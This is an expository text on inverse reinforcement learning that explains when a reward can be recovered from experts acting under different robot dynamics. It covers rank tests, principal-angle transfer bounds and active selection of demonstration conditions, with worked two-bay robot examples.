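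Engineers can also transfer behaviour directly, without learning a reward. *OmniAct* (2026) trains a single policy for many robot bodies and reports a 63% success rate on simulated robots not included in training, about five percentage points above the next best method. *X-Diffusion* (2025) adds human demonstrations to a robot's training data but leaves out the parts that the robot could not reproduce. The human data helped most on tasks where people's movements suited the robot's dynamics. Earlier methods that used human data less selectively sometimes did worse than training on robot data alone.

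A recording from one machine may not be enough to learn a reward that works on several. In experiments by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carefully choosing the conditions for the demonstrations reduced the number needed by up to a factor of five.

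## Combining experts who act under different transition functions

Differences between two machines can help a learner identify the reward if it has demonstrations from both and knows both transition functions. Demonstrations from one environment allow the value function V to take any value in each state. If two experts share a reward but act under different transition functions, the V chosen for the first must give the same reward as the V chosen for the second. Few pairs of value functions meet this condition.

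Write V₁ and V₂ for the two value functions, and E₁ and E₂ for averages over next states in the two environments. Setting the two formulas for the reward equal gives

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s).

Each state-action pair gives one such equation, so n states and k actions give nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. An observer can estimate the right-hand side of each equation by counting actions.

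Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if constant functions are the only solutions when the right-hand side of the equation is zero. They prove that if two experts in such environments share a reward, their policies determine it up to a constant. The environments may differ in transition functions, discount factors or both. In a random problem with ten states and five actions, a reward fitted to one policy reproduced that policy almost exactly but was wrong. Adding a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, made the errors about ten times smaller.

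Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a matrix rank test in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, whose rank is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 random problems with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required. The condition also held on a 100-cell grid where one expert moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one with probability 0.4, and the other with probability 0.2. Given the exact policies and transition functions, the method recovered the reward up to a constant, including a different penalty for each direction of movement.

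### A robot with two bays

Suppose a robot can be in a left bay or a right bay, and can choose to stay or switch. Each action succeeds with probability p. A failed attempt to stay moves the robot to the other bay, and a failed attempt to switch leaves it where it is. One expert acts with p = 0.9 and the other with p = 0.6, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. The coefficients are:

| State and action | V₁(left) | V₁(right) | V₂(left) | V₂(right) |
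|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0.19 | −0.09 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| Right, stay | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.36 | −0.46 |
| Left, switch | 0.91 | −0.81 | −0.64 | 0.54 |
| Right, switch | −0.81 | 0.91 | 0.54 | −0.64 |

Every row sums to zero, so adding the same constant to all four values changes nothing, and the rank is at most 3. The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, which makes one equation redundant. Subtracting the second row from the first, and the fourth from the third, leaves two equations in the differences between the bays. Their coefficients are 0.28 and −0.82 in one, and 1.72 and −1.18 in the other. The determinant is

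0.82 × 1.72 − 0.28 × 1.18 = 1.08.

The determinant is not zero, so the two equations are independent. Together with the equation for the sum, they give a system of rank 3, which leaves only a constant undetermined. For general success probabilities, the determinant is 4γ(p₁ − p₂), which is zero if the two robots slip equally often.

Now suppose the true reward is 1 per step in the right bay and 0 in the left, whatever the action. The first expert then chooses the action that aims for the right bay 67% of the time, and the second does so 54% of the time. Two explanations are possible for either expert alone. The right bay may be worth x more than the left, or the expert may simply like the actions that aim for it, which adds c to their reward. Choosing such an action makes the right bay more likely by 2p − 1, so the log-odds of choosing it are c + γ(2p − 1)x:

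c + 0.72x = 0.72

c + 0.18x = 0.18.

The first equation alone allows x = 0 and c = 0.72, which would mean the expert doesn't care where the robot is. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x = 1 and c = 0, the true reward.

Different noise levels can therefore be useful. At p = 0.5, the actions have no effect on where the robot ends up, so any preference between them must come from the actions themselves. An expert's choices at this noise level would reveal c directly.

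If the second robot had p = 0.89 instead, the subtraction would leave only 0.018x. Misjudging the first expert's 67% by one percentage point would then change the estimate of x by about 2.5, enough to reverse which bay the expert appears to prefer. With p = 0.6, the same mistake changes the estimate by 0.08. Estimating x with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 3,000 observed choices per robot with p = 0.6 and about 2.8 million with p = 0.89.

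### Testing the rank with estimated probabilities

Estimation errors can make the rank test misleading. Suppose both robots have p = 0.9, but a thousand trials of each give estimates of 0.905 and 0.893. The estimated matrix then has rank 3, although the true one has rank 2 and the reward is not identifiable.

Rolland and colleagues therefore use the matrix's second-smallest singular value, σ, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another independent equation. If every estimated transition matrix lies within ε of the true one in spectral norm (the most by which the error can stretch a vector of length 1), the true rank is sufficient whenever

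σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

In the two-bay example, σ is 0.2 for success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the test passes if the estimates of p are within about 0.055 of the truth, which takes about 300 trials per robot. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.89, σ is 0.015 and the estimates must be within 0.004, which takes more than 20,000 trials per robot. Passing the test shows only that the reward is identifiable in principle. The stability of the answer depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to σ, as Cao and colleagues point out.

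### Weather and other outside influences

Some environments fail the rank test no matter how many experts the learner observes. Suppose the yard robot's state includes the weather. Adding 5 to the reward of every rainy state would not change any expert's choices, because no action makes rain more or less likely. Rolland and colleagues prove that any exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value, prevents full recovery of the reward. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

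The robot often doesn't need the missing information. It can plan its routes without knowing how much worse rain is than sunshine. It would need this information only if it could influence the conditions, for example by asking someone to dry the floor.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this weaker goal. Every reward that fits the observed experts gives optimal behaviour in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a grid where a random wind pushed the agent one cell further after each move. The reward was never identifiable, but observing experts under four different wind distributions was enough to plan optimally under new ones. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the exogenous variable can take.

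Known reward features can make it possible to recover the reward fully even when the rank is too low for an unrestricted reward. In a model of a company's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799 because productivity varied independently of the company's actions. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features made the weights exactly identifiable.

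### Identification from one environment

A second environment is unnecessary if the reward depends only on the state. In the two-bay example, c is then 0, and the first expert alone gives x = 1. Like an anchor action, this assumption supplies the missing information about the reward.

Cao and colleagues show that when a state-only reward fits the policy, it can be recovered up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose average over next states is the same for every action. When transitions are random, the linking condition used by AIRL is sufficient if each state also has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Two actions are enough for the two bays unless p = 0.5.

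An observer can partly check whether the reward depends only on the state, because most policies fit no such reward. In the two-bay example, a state-only reward requires the expert to aim for the right bay equally often from either side. If the expert aims for it 67% of the time from the right bay but only 50% of the time from the left, the reward must also depend on the actions. Rolland and colleagues note that the condition for recovering a state-only reward is the same as that for recovering a general reward from two experts who differ only in their discount factors.

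A known deadline can also help. Suppose the two-bay task ends after a fixed number of steps, with no reward afterwards. The last choice cannot affect later rewards, so its log-odds equal c. One step earlier they equal c + 0.72x, and the difference gives x. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that stay the same over time, under conditions on which states the robot can reach and how much its actions change the time it spends in each. The observer must estimate the policy separately for each time step, which requires many recordings of the task.

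### Angles between transition functions

A reward recovered from finite data can almost fit both experts and still be badly wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a good state and a bad one. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action has a tiny effect in one of the states. The rank condition holds however small that effect is, but both experts choose almost at random, so even the opposite of the true reward fits them almost perfectly.

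In a new environment where the robot can choose to stay in the good state, the expert would stay 66% of the time, but a robot trained on the reversed reward would stay only 36%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. For each environment's transition function, the reward changes that leave the expert's policy unchanged form a subspace of the space of all rewards. An observer of both experts cannot detect a change that lies in both subspaces and can hardly detect one that lies in the first and very close to the second.

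Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to subspaces of higher dimension. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Here the first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-bay example, the second angle is about 26° for success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and 0.7° for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.89.

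Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward, where θ is the second principal angle and C depends on the problem. Changing the second robot's success probability from 0.6 to 0.89 makes the angle's contribution to this bound nearly 1,400 times larger.

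C can be so small that the bound is no help in deciding how much data to collect. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1 and an entropy weight of 1, 1/C includes a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. Halving the entropy weight squares that factor, because the expert then takes inferior actions less often and so reveals less about how bad they are. The researchers stress that the bound covers the worst case, and leave how much it could be improved as an open question.

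A reward learned from only one expert is guaranteed to transfer approximately to nearby environments. The bound grows with the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and perfect data cannot remove this term. A robot with p = 0.89 therefore adds little information for a learner that has already seen one with p = 0.9, but a reward learned at p = 0.9 will work well on that robot.

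The experiments used a grid with two simulated experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The wind pushed the agent off course with a probability between 0.01 and 1. With stronger winds, the two environments differed more, and the learned reward was closer to the true one and transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions had swapped directions. The learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert, far more than a person could give on a physical robot.

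### Choosing where to demonstrate

When demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, an engineer can use a method developed by Villin and colleagues to choose the conditions that will reveal most about the expert's reward. The engineer supplies a finite set of possible dynamics and a list of reward features, and the expert demonstrates under whichever dynamics the algorithm selects.

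During a warm-up phase, the algorithm cycles through all the dynamics because it has too little information about the reward to identify the informative ones. It then estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour under each would respond to small changes in the reward weights. It compares this with the information already collected and requests a demonstration under the dynamics with the largest potential gain.

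After the warm-up, the loss under the worst of the available dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the demonstrations can reveal, but not on how many dynamics are available. The researchers' guarantee for simple cycling gets worse with each redundant choice of dynamics. For dynamics outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that term.

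In their analysis, transition noise also increases the number of demonstrations that the guarantee requires. The expert's feature totals vary between demonstrations partly because of the expert's choices, which carry information about the reward, and partly because of random transitions, which do not. Demonstrations at a second noise level can make a reward identifiable, but if that level is higher, more of them are needed to average out the randomness.

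Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows this loss multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, for sets of dynamics that differed from one another evenly or unevenly.

| Method | Evenly different dynamics | Unevenly different dynamics |
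|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one fixed dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert under one fixed dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from using several dynamics, regardless of which ones. The choice matters more in the second column, where some dynamics are nearly redundant and others are unusual. With only one source of demonstrations, copying the expert's actions worked better than learning a reward, so a learned reward does not always transfer better.

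In a second test, the algorithm could choose among 100 mazes, each with three goals of unknown value. Without the warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. This is the fivefold saving mentioned in the previous section, but the guarantee does not cover the version without the warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The warm-up length required by the theory depends on the unknown reward, so the test used a third of the budget instead.

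The algorithm often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. An expert who cannot succeed can still be informative, as with the two-bay robot at p = 0.5. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that the accessible cells all have the same reward.

### Payload, friction and damaged wheels

None of these experiments used a physical robot or a human demonstrator, but robotics labs can easily change the relevant conditions. Villin and colleagues suggest varying the mass, friction or starting position of the objects a robot handles. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert who adapts as the environment changes.

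The yard robot would be a good candidate. Suppose the operator takes the short path 88% of the time when the ground is dry and 12% of the time when the slip probability is 0.4. The dry choices imply that the short path's reward, before any slip penalty, is 2 higher than the detour's. The wet choices imply that the risk of slipping lowers the short path's expected reward by 4, so the penalty for a slip is 10. An observer could then predict that the operator would choose each path half the time at a slip probability of 0.2, and test that prediction with a few more crossings.

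A useful change must alter what the actions do without altering what the operator wants. Water on the ground probably does this. A heavier payload might not, because the operator may drive more gently to protect a valuable load. A damaged wheel changes the success rates of turns, but the operator may also avoid turns to protect the wheel. The equations would attribute such changes in the reward to the dynamics. If two experts have different rewards, often no common reward will fit both, which would reveal the problem. However, with few actions there are few surplus equations to check.

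The expert must also be soft-optimal with a known entropy weight, which Villin and colleagues call the temperature. If the assumed weight is wrong by the same factor in both environments, the inferred reward is only rescaled, but an error that differs between environments distorts the reward further. Suppose the operator of the two-bay robot concentrates harder when p falls to 0.6, which halves the entropy weight, and so aims for the right bay 59% of the time instead of 54%. An observer who assumes a weight of 1 in both environments would infer x = 0.67 and c = 0.24, and wrongly conclude that the operator likes the actions themselves. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, with an extra error that grows with the expert's loss.

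The engineer needs good estimates of both transition functions, and the experts need to know them too. Suppose the operator doesn't know that the second robot succeeds only 60% of the time, and keeps aiming for the right bay 67% of the time. The two equations then give x = 0 and c = 0.72, so the observer would conclude that the operator has no preference between the bays.
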